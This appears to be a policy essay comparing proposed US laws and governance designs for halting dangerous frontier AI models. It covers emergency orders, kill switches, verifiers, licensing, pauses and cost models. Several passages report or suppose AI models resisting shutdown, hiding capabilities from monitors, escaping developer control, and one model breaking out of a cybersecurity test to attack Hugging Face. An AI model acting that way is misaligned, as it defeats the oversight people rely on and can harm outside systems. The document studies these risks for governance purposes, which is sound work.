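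The same month, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill for a federal programme to evaluate AI systems, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

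Three other senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked in October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

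| Proposal | What the government could do | Condition | Timing and review | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Fine developers up to $1 million a day | A breach of the safety requirements | Standing duties | Discussion draft; one part became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | Commerce secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Immediate; up to 45 days before a final order that courts can review | In House committee |
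| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Limit, suspend or shut down a model | Homeland Security secretary finds that a serious incident has occurred | Immediate, with no end date; an appeals court can review it | Introduced in the House |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Assess and monitor AI systems | Evaluation no longer left to industry | Standing programme | Sponsors still seeking a vote |
| AI Safety Board bill | Examine a model | A developer plans to release it | 45 days' access before release | Not passed |
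| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Block the release of certain models | Officials judge the model unsafe | Company can challenge the decision in federal court | In negotiation |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Block a model | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | Government must make its case to a court | Anthropic revising the wording on state laws |
| House Democrats' plans | Pass new rules on AI risk | Likely focus on national security | After they take control in January | Waiting for the new Congress |

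None of these had become law by early December. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. Lieu has suggested a bipartisan committee on AI to House Democratic leaders.

President Trump may well veto any such bill Congress passes. In September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects a veto and doubts that enough Republicans would vote to override it (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

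### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary decision that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order requires a written finding, with facts and reasons. With either kind of order, the secretary may restrict only particular users or uses, or lift the restriction for versions with a specified safeguard.

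Before issuing a provisional order, the secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent, but must explain why in writing.

If Commerce serves a provisional order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the secretary must decide by 10 April. The secretary must share the evidence behind the order and show that this evidence is "adequate", which the bill doesn't define. A final order issued on 10 April lasts until 9 July and can be renewed after a new finding. The developer can go to court from 10 April, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it.

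Until the final order, courts can hear only constitutional challenges. In this example, the model would be unavailable for 40 days before a judge could consider whether the evidence justified the order. The June suspension was shorter, so a similar one could begin and end under this bill without that review. The company would at least know what it was accused of and what would get the order lifted. Congress would receive a copy within three days, but the public would see only final orders.

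The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as the California and New York laws. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be a year away. Officials would want this reading because it would let them act on a test result before anyone was hurt. A developer would probably argue that Congress meant something closer to an emergency.

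A more serious weakness is the definition of a frontier model, which requires more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute. The regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it, so if developers found ways to train dangerous models with less compute, officials could not extend the emergency power to cover them.

The bill would also give officials few options between demanding reports and imposing an emergency order until they wrote strong rules on when developers must fix problems. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months and recommend fixes, and officials could order an extra assessment after an incident. But the bill explicitly requires developers only to describe what they intend to do about the recommendations.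 It leaves the question of when a fix becomes compulsory to later regulations.

### An order that waits for an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act offers more choice between mild and severe measures. It directs the Homeland Security secretary to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" that would let companies slow a model down, disable one capability, return to an earlier version, suspend the model or shut it down. Companies would have to build these controls in advance. The controls are valuable whoever gives the order, because a company that has only an off switch cannot apply a narrower restriction.

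The secretary could order proportionate action once a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding a capability from monitoring, or escaping its developer's control. Unintended conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million of damage would also count. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would have 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. Ignoring an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

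Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Lieu and Moran introduced the bill days after news broke of the attack on Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that attack, because its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and OpenAI's model had been taking a cybersecurity test. A government lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured when the model broke out. The bill would be clearer if the exclusion ended as soon as a model affected a system outside the test.

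The FRONTIER Act would deal with this better. It would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened.

### The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would give the government much more to do before an emergency. Its proposal would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Officials would review the compute threshold regularly and could lower it, unlike the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. They would eventually replace the compute threshold with a definition based on capability.

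**Standards.** Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five risks: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models acting outside human control. Federal standards would set a minimum level of protection, which officials would update regularly but could not lower. The framework would have to state the conditions for stopping work on a model. If officials and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, the developer would halt development or release until they had settled the question.

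This demanding default gives the company a reason to produce evidence quickly, but an examiner could also stop a project just by disputing a safeguard. A deadline for resolving these disputes would be essential, but ARI does not propose one.

**Assurance.** Government teams would test the models and examine each company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. They would check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. Private verifiers might later help check compliance, but officials would always judge adequacy themselves.

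**Visibility into automated research.** Developers would file confidential reports every three months on how much of their research AI was doing, and would report any major change within four business days. ARI modeled this on the quarterly and urgent reports that American public companies file for investors. The reports would cover things an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research and the proportion of its results that a person had reviewed. Developers' own estimates of the time AI saved would only supplement these measures.

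Such a report would have given officials direct evidence on the question METR studied at Anthropic. It might also have shown how much human oversight remained. ARI would not allow companies to be penalized merely for reporting truthfully, which would remove one reason for them to ignore bad news.

An emergency order would let a senior official immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release. The order would expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force during an expedited court review, but would lapse if the court took too long. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

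Using the dates in the earlier example, an order issued on 1 March would expire on 4 March unless the government had gone to court by then. That is much better protection than 40 days without ordinary review. But the government would have only three days to assemble a technical case, which would be difficult if it had just learned of the problem. Regular examinations would help, because officials would already have the company's documents and know its staff.

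### Amodei's November plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law:

- a company risk assessment each time a developer starts training a frontier model or using it internally, with public disclosure of serious incidents
- mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license
- outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees
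- a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build its successors
- limits on how fast the whole industry advances

The government could block a release, or training and internal use, if it found an "unacceptable risk to the public". This standard is much easier to meet than the one in Anthropic's leaked bill, which would have required officials to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Evaluators would also need a licence, which the leaked bill did not require. Amodei wants a defined process to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions, but the outline omits most of the details that determine how such a power works, including the deadlines.

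In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the testing, the evaluators and the power to block. Lifland thinks the science of assessing these risks is too immature for even a careful process to avoid contested judgements, but would still rather have the government make those judgements than leave companies to judge their own work.

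The waiting period would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. It avoids much of the argument about proof because officials would have to show only that a model was significantly more capable than earlier ones, not that it was dangerous. This would still cause disputes, since a company could divide a large improvement into several small ones and argue that none was significant.

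METR's November study of Anthropic took 78 days, so the wait would allow time for about one investigation of that depth. The wait would accomplish little if the evaluators were not ready to start on the first day.

Lifland estimates that such a wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians with wide uncertainty, based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland therefore considers the wait useful but too short, and would prefer to pause AI research while seeking an agreement with China. Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and would rely on export controls and better security to keep China from catching up.

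### Capture by large firms

In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it oversees. There is reason for suspicion, because a company that helps write the law may choose duties it already meets, and a large firm can afford lawyers and auditors that a smaller rival cannot.

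High thresholds answer part of this objection, because the FRONTIER Act's verification duties would apply only to a few enormous companies, not to ordinary start-ups. Those companies could still influence the people who examine them, however. Their small number makes this more likely, since a verifier with five clients would lose a large part of its income if one left.

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer choose its own verifier. The government would license verifiers, check their independence and revoke the licences of those that failed. But the bill would protect a licensed verifier from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless someone proves wilful misconduct. This protection might attract more firms to the work, but ARI would allow it only while government examiners were doing the same checks. ARI warns against private verifiers that have "immunity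 from [their] own negligent conduct".

ARI's other precautions are more convincing. Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers. No verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer, and examiners would rotate between companies. Officials and verifiers would also face limits on taking jobs with the developers they had examined. Each developer would have two verifiers for each risk, and the government would eventually assign one of them if there were enough good verifiers. These rules would hinder capture and make it easier to notice, but they would not prevent it.

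### Officials who use the power for other ends

A power to stop dangerous models could also help an administration punish a company it dislikes. This is harder if the government must give written reasons and share its evidence, and a court can examine both. The FRONTIER Act also forbids a second provisional order against similar activity unless the facts are materially different, so an official could not keep renewing a weakly supported order.

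Under the bill, this procedure would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other order on that ground would be unenforceable. But the rule applies only to orders issued for that reason. An administration might say it was restricting exports to protect military secrets, and a court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason. Congress could close much of this gap by applying the same procedure to any order that takes a general-purpose model off the market on safety or security grounds.

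Judicial review also does little about favoritism. A court can cancel an order against a company the administration dislikes, but it will rarely hear about an order that officials chose not to issue against a company the administration favors. Requiring officials to explain why they did not act after a serious finding, and to send Congress a copy of the explanation, would cover some of these cases.

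The information companies report also needs protection. The FRONTIER Act restricts incident reports to staff with a specific need to see them, and the AI Kill Switch Act exempts companies' confidential submissions from public records laws, but neither bill limits what else the government can do with the material. An intelligence agency might want to use a new hacking technique described in a report, and a department negotiating a contract with a developer could benefit from knowing the developer's weaknesses. If companies expected this, they would write down less. A better rule would let officials use the information only to assess and reduce AI risks, with a narrow exception for warning potential victims. It would also require a record of everyone who had seen the information.

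Expiry dates are another safeguard. Orders under the FRONTIER Act expire, but the power to issue them does not. ARI would end its whole system after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the Government Accountability Office would review each part before then. The deadline would force legislators to reconsider powers they had granted when they knew little about the technology. But Congress has struggled to pass any law on frontier AI, so a useful system could disappear because legislators were deadlocked over something else. Nine years is also a long time to wait before correcting a mistake, so ARI's regular updates to the standards matter more than the final deadline.

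### Proof that arrives too late

Some of the worst dangers may leave no clear evidence until it is too late to act. This objection applies most strongly to the AI Kill Switch Act, which allows emergency orders only after an incident has happened. Anthropic's leaked bill would have let officials act earlier, but only after persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

A low standard of proof would allow earlier action, and the extra false alarms would be tolerable if the first measure were short. A sensible law could let officials suspend a model for a few days on reasonable suspicion, but require substantial evidence to continue the suspension for several weeks and stronger proof to ban the model permanently. ARI's 72-hour order comes closest to this design. The FRONTIER Act also starts with a lower standard, but its first order can last 45 days, which is long for an order based on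 a preliminary opinion.

Even the lowest standard does not help if a model conceals its abilities or nobody has tested it. ARI's examinations and Amodei's waiting period may therefore prevent more harm than the emergency powers, because they apply before anyone has proved anything and produce the evidence that officials would later need in court.

### What happens to state laws

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act see this as one of its main benefits. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Democratic co-sponsor Scott Peters said he wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". The argument has some force, because a company that must report one incident to several states, using different definitions and deadlines, will spend time on paperwork that it could spend responding to the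 incident.

Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake" when the Great American AI Act appeared. He argued that it would turn the existing minimum into a maximum and stop states from responding to new harms, Roll Call reported. Trahan's office, however, had said in a document released with the draft that the bill would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, and that the states' attorneys general could still enforce them.

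The proposals differ widely on how much states would lose:

| Proposal | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Overrides laws on developing AI models for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Overrides new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| ARI's blueprint | A company that meets an equal or stronger federal rule also satisfies the state's; states can go further |
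| Amodei's plan | Federal law is mainly a minimum; states can go further in most areas |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal law should replace, at most, the specific state rules it already covers. Both, like ARI, also want companies to remain liable in court for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the regulations.

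ARI's version would remove most of the duplication while still letting a state act first. This matters because the states have moved faster than Congress, and every American law that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks is a state law. If a federal law stopped states from changing those duties and Congress then failed to update the federal ones, nobody could correct the definitions that did not cover the July break-ins.

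The FRONTIER Act could also temporarily reduce what governments know. It gives federal officials 180 days to set up incident reporting, and developers a year to publish their safety frameworks. But the ban on state requirements has no delayed start, so it would presumably apply as soon as the president signed the bill. California's reporting duties might then stop months before the federal ones began. The ban covers laws that impose "new" obligations, and California could argue that this exempts its existing law, but developers would have strong reason to dispute that. Congress could avoid the problem by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was working.

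## Graduated response compared with a single regime

Most of the bills that would let officials stop a model require evidence about that particular model first. Some critics of this approach want little more than a few light duties for every developer. Others want to require developers to get permission before they train or release a model, or want frontier development to stop for years. Under any of these proposals, every covered developer would face the same rules, whatever officials learned about its models.

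### The case for light rules

Officials who don't understand a technology tend to write bad rules for it, and a bad rule is hard to remove once companies have organised their business around it. Strict rules also delay useful products, such as medicines, and few people campaign for products that don't exist yet. David Sacks made part of this argument in May 2026, when he opposed even a voluntary review. Jensen Huang disagreed with the idea of a slowdown that September, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Huang runs the chipmaker Nvidia, which would lose sales if AI companies bought fewer chips.

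*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out a more developed alternative to a central regulator. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The bodies would compete, so one bad set of standards would not bind the whole industry. Ball expects any capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within a year, which would let many more people use it. Ball argues that a government that aimed for complete control would fail, so it should settle for "a modicum of order".

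*Both eyes open* (2023) gives this idea some theoretical support. In its simulations, a market of private regulators balanced risk against over-regulation much better than a government that regulated AI companies directly, provided the government was unsure how dangerous the technology was and carefully designed the incentives it gave the private regulators.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied when penalties do more harm than good. In their model, two teams race for a large prize, and each can take safety precautions or skip them to go faster. Suppose skipping them makes a team 1.5 times as fast. If skipping them brings less than a 33% chance of disaster, the teams do better overall by taking the risk, and a penalty only makes them poorer. If the chance is above 78%, teams learn to take precautions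 without any penalty. Penalties help only when the chance is between those two figures, and early on a government can't tell which range a technology falls in.

Han and colleagues therefore let teams choose whether to promise to act safely, and punish only those who break the promise. This did well in every version of a short race they considered. But in their model, a careless team that causes a disaster loses its own winnings and hurts nobody else. If outsiders can be hurt, a 33% chance of disaster is no longer tolerable, and the case for leaving risk-takers alone weakens or disappears. The result also depends on a penalty for broken promises, which the voluntary accord of September 2026 lacked.

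An obvious objection to light rules is that developers' interests differ from the public's. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money" and expects the worst outcomes from a few unregulated companies racing for customers and investors. A related weakness of Ball's opt-in scheme is that the developer with the most to hide can stay out and accept the risk of being sued.

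A weak rule imposed on the wrong company can make products less safe than no rule would. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one company that creates a general-purpose AI and another that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product and spends the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5 units, so the product has 1 unit of safety and each company makes a profit of 0.75.

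Now suppose the government requires the adapter's product, which already scores 1, to score at least 0.9. The creator can stop spending on safety, because the adapter must then supply the whole 0.9 to stay in business. The creator's profit rises to 0.9, the adapter's falls to 0.09, and the product is less safe than before. Requiring the creator to add at least 0.5 would bring the score back to 1. When Laufer and colleagues also let the two companies bargain over revenue, they found that weak rules on adapters alone backfired across a wide range of settings, while stronger rules on both companies could leave both better off. This is an argument against regulating only the uses of AI, which Ball also considers insufficient.

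### The case for licences

Under a licensing system, a developer has to wait for officials' approval before proceeding. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes three points at which the government could require approval: before a company trains a model, before it publishes the weights, and before it lets outside software connect to the model. American aviation regulators similarly issue one certificate for an aircraft's design and another for manufacturing copies.

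The advantage of licensing is greatest when nobody can tell whether a model is safe. A graduated response usually leaves such a model on sale until someone finds a problem, whereas licensing keeps it off sale until the developer makes a convincing case that it is safe. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, two campaigners for stricter rules, want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025).

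Licensing also gives developers a procedure, which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues would protect their legal rights well enough even if courts treated a model's output as protected speech. Anthropic would probably have preferred such a procedure to the letter it received in June.

Governments could introduce licensing gradually. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that developers first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually wait for approval, as organisers of rocket launches and some biological experiments already do. The government would let only companies that complied have access to the most advanced chips. Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on computing power, and says the plan would be much less attractive otherwise. That assumption looks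 weaker now that most of Anthropic's 2026 models are known to have needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The best objection to licensing from supporters of a graduated response is that it relies on the same imperfect tests. An examiner who can't tell safe models from dangerous ones must either refuse nearly everything or approve models because their paperwork is good, which gives the public false assurance. Scholefield and colleagues quote AISI's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Anderljung and colleagues add that heavy rules could drive companies to countries with lighter ones, which would leave the first government with less information.

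### China's registration system

China already has something close to a uniform entry requirement. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots, regardless of the size of the company or the computing power used to train them.

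A technical standard published in February 2024 requires a service to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so the requirement did not stop companies from entering the market.

The system is graded in several ways. Research, internal use and services offered only abroad fall outside it. A company that builds an app on an already registered model goes through a simpler procedure with a local office. After a service has launched, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly, or order it to correct a problem by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The system therefore combines a uniform entry requirement with a series of steps much like the enforcement pyramid.

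China's experience shows that a government can run an entry requirement for hundreds of services when the test is cheap and standard. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because the assessments deal mainly with content, including political content, and testing whether a chatbot refuses a forbidden question is far easier than testing whether it could help to design a pathogen.

### The case for a pause

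A pause does not depend on telling safe models from dangerous ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 is not enough if the driver doesn't know where the edge is, and Häggström thinks Anthropic's actual offer amounts to slowing to 85.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the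 talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict large-scale training and dangerous research. People could keep using existing AI applications, but the agreement would limit future progress. Because the two countries don't trust each other, much of the proposal is about verification.

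Some proposed limits are very low. One draft treaty that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would prohibit training with more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, according to Belfield.

Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits would arrive later, and he believes companies can build AI safely. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects on more practical grounds that a country that halts may later have to resume in a worse position. Leicht would rather let governments set the pace of AI development, faster when security is good and slower when institutions can't keep up.

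*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that American limits would also slow China, since its companies learn from American models' answers and could steal American methods. This is a fair point for a short slowdown but a weaker one for a longer slowdown, because a country catching up by copying can eventually do its own research.

### The case for a graduated response

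Whittlestone and Clark, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act all want measures that vary with the evidence, although they disagree about how much developers should do beforehand. They argue partly that, if most models are harmless, strict rules raise costs for every developer and customer because of the danger posed by a few. A government that acts on evidence can also begin with an inexpensive measure, learn from the results, and reverse a mistake.

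Supporters of light rules distrust the discretion a graduated response gives officials, and the suspension of Anthropic's models in June gave them a good example. Supporters of strict rules think the evidence will come too late or never. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) develops this second objection against a scheme in which auditors halt a company's work if its argument for a model's safety doesn't convince them.

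Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make such an argument properly for a very capable model. The auditors would have to rely on loose judgement, under heavy commercial pressure to approve, and could end up certifying dangerous work. Stopping only dangerous releases would also leave the research behind them open to theft. And if a bad finding leads to a halt, companies have a reason to avoid tests that might reveal problems and to keep their best models out of public view.

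Westover also admits that such a scheme might halt work for too long. As a stopgap, he prefers a fixed limit, such as keeping every model out of AI research until it is six months old. This would avoid arguments about whether a particular model was dangerous.

A single regime of fixed limits would still depend on information, because a government could not enforce the limits without knowing what companies were doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors. Developers would therefore have to report how they use their computing power, and outside auditors would have to check the reports. This information would be simpler than what a graduated response needs, because auditors can probably count chips and hours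 more reliably than they can judge whether a model is dangerous.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps show what the choice depends on. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model does 1,000 units of harm if nobody intervenes. Strict measures cost 60 per model and prevent all the harm. Under a graduated response, the government spends 5 to monitor each model and applies the strict measures only to those it flags. It wrongly flags 10% of the safe models.

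| Average cost per model | Light rules | Strict rules | Graduated, 80% of dangerous models caught | Graduated, 50% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Strict measures on dangerous models | 0 | 6 | 4.8 | 3 |
| Strict measures on safe models | 0 | 54 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Harm | 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| **Total** | **100** | **60** | **35.2** | **63.4** |

In the 80% column, for example, the dangerous models that a graduated response misses cause harm of 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20, which is most of its total loss. False alarms add 0.9 × 0.1 × 60 = 5.4. Under strict rules for every model, 54 of the total burden of 60 falls on safe models.

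If d is the share of dangerous models that officials catch in time, the graduated response costs 110.4 − 94d. It beats light rules when d is above about 11% and strict rules when d is above about 54%. So even poor monitoring is better than none here, but it must be fairly good to beat treating every model as dangerous.

Suppose officials still catch 80% of dangerous models, but 30% of the harm happens before they act. This adds 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 24 and brings the total to 59.2, barely less than the total under strict rules. The two totals are equal when about 31% of the harm happens before officials act.

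Irreversible harm makes these conditions harder to meet. The 30% counts in full if people can repair none of the early damage, but as only 15% if they can repair half. If the harm comes in a single event, such as the theft of a model's weights, all of it may happen before officials act. The graduated response would then cost 115.2, more than doing nothing.

Irreversible harm is often larger too. If a dangerous model does 10,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, the loss from strict rules is still 60 units, but officials would have to catch about 96% of dangerous models before a graduated response led to a smaller loss. Even if they caught every one, they would have to act before more than about 4% of the harm occurred. No existing test of AI models has been shown to be that accurate.

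The best choice also depends on what share of models are dangerous. If the harm is 1,000, officials catch 80% of dangerous models and there is no early harm, the graduated response has the lowest expected loss when that share is between about 1.5% and 20%. Light rules do better below that range, and strict rules do better above it. Much of the disagreement among the three camps may stem from different estimates of this share, which nobody knows.

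The example favors strict rules by assuming that they prevent all the harm. A pause might come close, but a licensing agency could approve some dangerous models by mistake. If it approved 20% of them, licensing would cost 80 per model, and a graduated response using the same tests would look considerably better. The example also assumes that a false alarm costs the full 60. If officials began with questions and a short restriction, most false alarms would cost much less.

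### Formal models of learning

The example treats each model as a single decision, whereas a real government learns over time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, analyse an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The technology speeds up growth but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. In simplified form, a sector should adopt when:

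yearly gain > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if stuck

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that a disaster would take two years on average to appear. The chance of disaster is then about 10% a year at first. If a sector has a 50% chance of getting stuck and would then lose 100, its expected loss is 5 a year, so it should not adopt for a gain of 3 a year. After two years without trouble, the chance that the technology is disastrous has fallen to about 8% and the expected loss to about 2.1 a year, so the sector should adopt.

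The best path for adoption is therefore slow at first and faster later. Under certain conditions, adoption should also be slower for a technology that improves faster, because the possible damage grows with its power, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the long-run gains. Companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Uniform rules help but generally can't achieve the best result, because the danger differs between sectors. Where rules can't be fully tailored to each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it may be better to prohibit the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

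This policy is graduated, but in the opposite direction from the enforcement pyramid. The government starts with tight limits where the danger is greatest and relaxes them as reassuring evidence accumulates. Starting strict makes more sense when early mistakes can't be undone.

The model also assumes that a year without incidents is evidence that the technology is safer. This is only partly true for frontier AI, because next year's systems will be different and more capable.

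Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish two ways of learning about a technology. Using it more widely reveals its effects but may cause irreversible harm. Waiting is safer but delays the benefits. Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, under which the government caps how far a company may scale up the technology in each period, based on what it has learned. The cap can rise or stay the same but never falls, because in their model nobody can reverse a technology's spread.

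They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result, even when the company knows more than the government and stands to gain more from taking risks. Society is no worse off if the company moves more slowly than the cap allows, perhaps because it has private reasons for caution. Among policies with this worst-case result, this policy is also the only one that a government will still want to carry out when the time comes, provided the technology has a limited number of possible levels.

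The result supports a strict limit that changes with the evidence, rather than a uniform regime or a purely reactive one. But a government would need to measure the level of the technology and stop companies from exceeding the limit. For AI, neither compute nor pretraining loss is a reliable enough measure, and Koh and Sanguanmoo do not claim to have solved that problem.

### Whether there is time for several steps

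A graduated response needs time between steps. Suppose officials allow two weeks for an information request, four for independent tests and four for the developer to fix a problem. The total of ten weeks is longer than the average gap between Anthropic's unreleased models of August, September and November. With AI already speeding up research at Anthropic, by METR's estimate, a government that takes one step at a time for each model may always be dealing with an old one.

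A delay to one part of the work may also gain very little time. In late November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" for an industry in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates this delay.

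Other forecasts use the same group's work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the effect of making developers wait before using each new AI model in their own research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rough estimate of the effect of a 15% cap on the share of computing power that developers spend on making AI more capable.

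| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
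| 15% cap on computing power from January 2027 | A runaway acceleration of AI research | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates share many assumptions, so their broad agreement does not independently confirm them. They do suggest that a standing limit on research slows progress much more than a single interruption to training. A waiting period has a modest effect because researchers continue working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean think even the year gained from the computing cap would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to prepare something more lasting.

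The two to three days are only part of the value of Anthropic's decision. The company said it delayed mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment, and its staff get the full six weeks for that. A government considering a similar measure should ask what the developer will fix in that time, as well as how much the measure slows frontier development.

For a graduated response to keep up with new models, officials would have to run some steps in parallel, such as requesting documents and testing a model in the same week. They would also need to aim measures at the company where they can, because an order about one model soon goes out of date. An order to secure the company's test environments, for example, also protects against its next model.

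### Principles first, rules later

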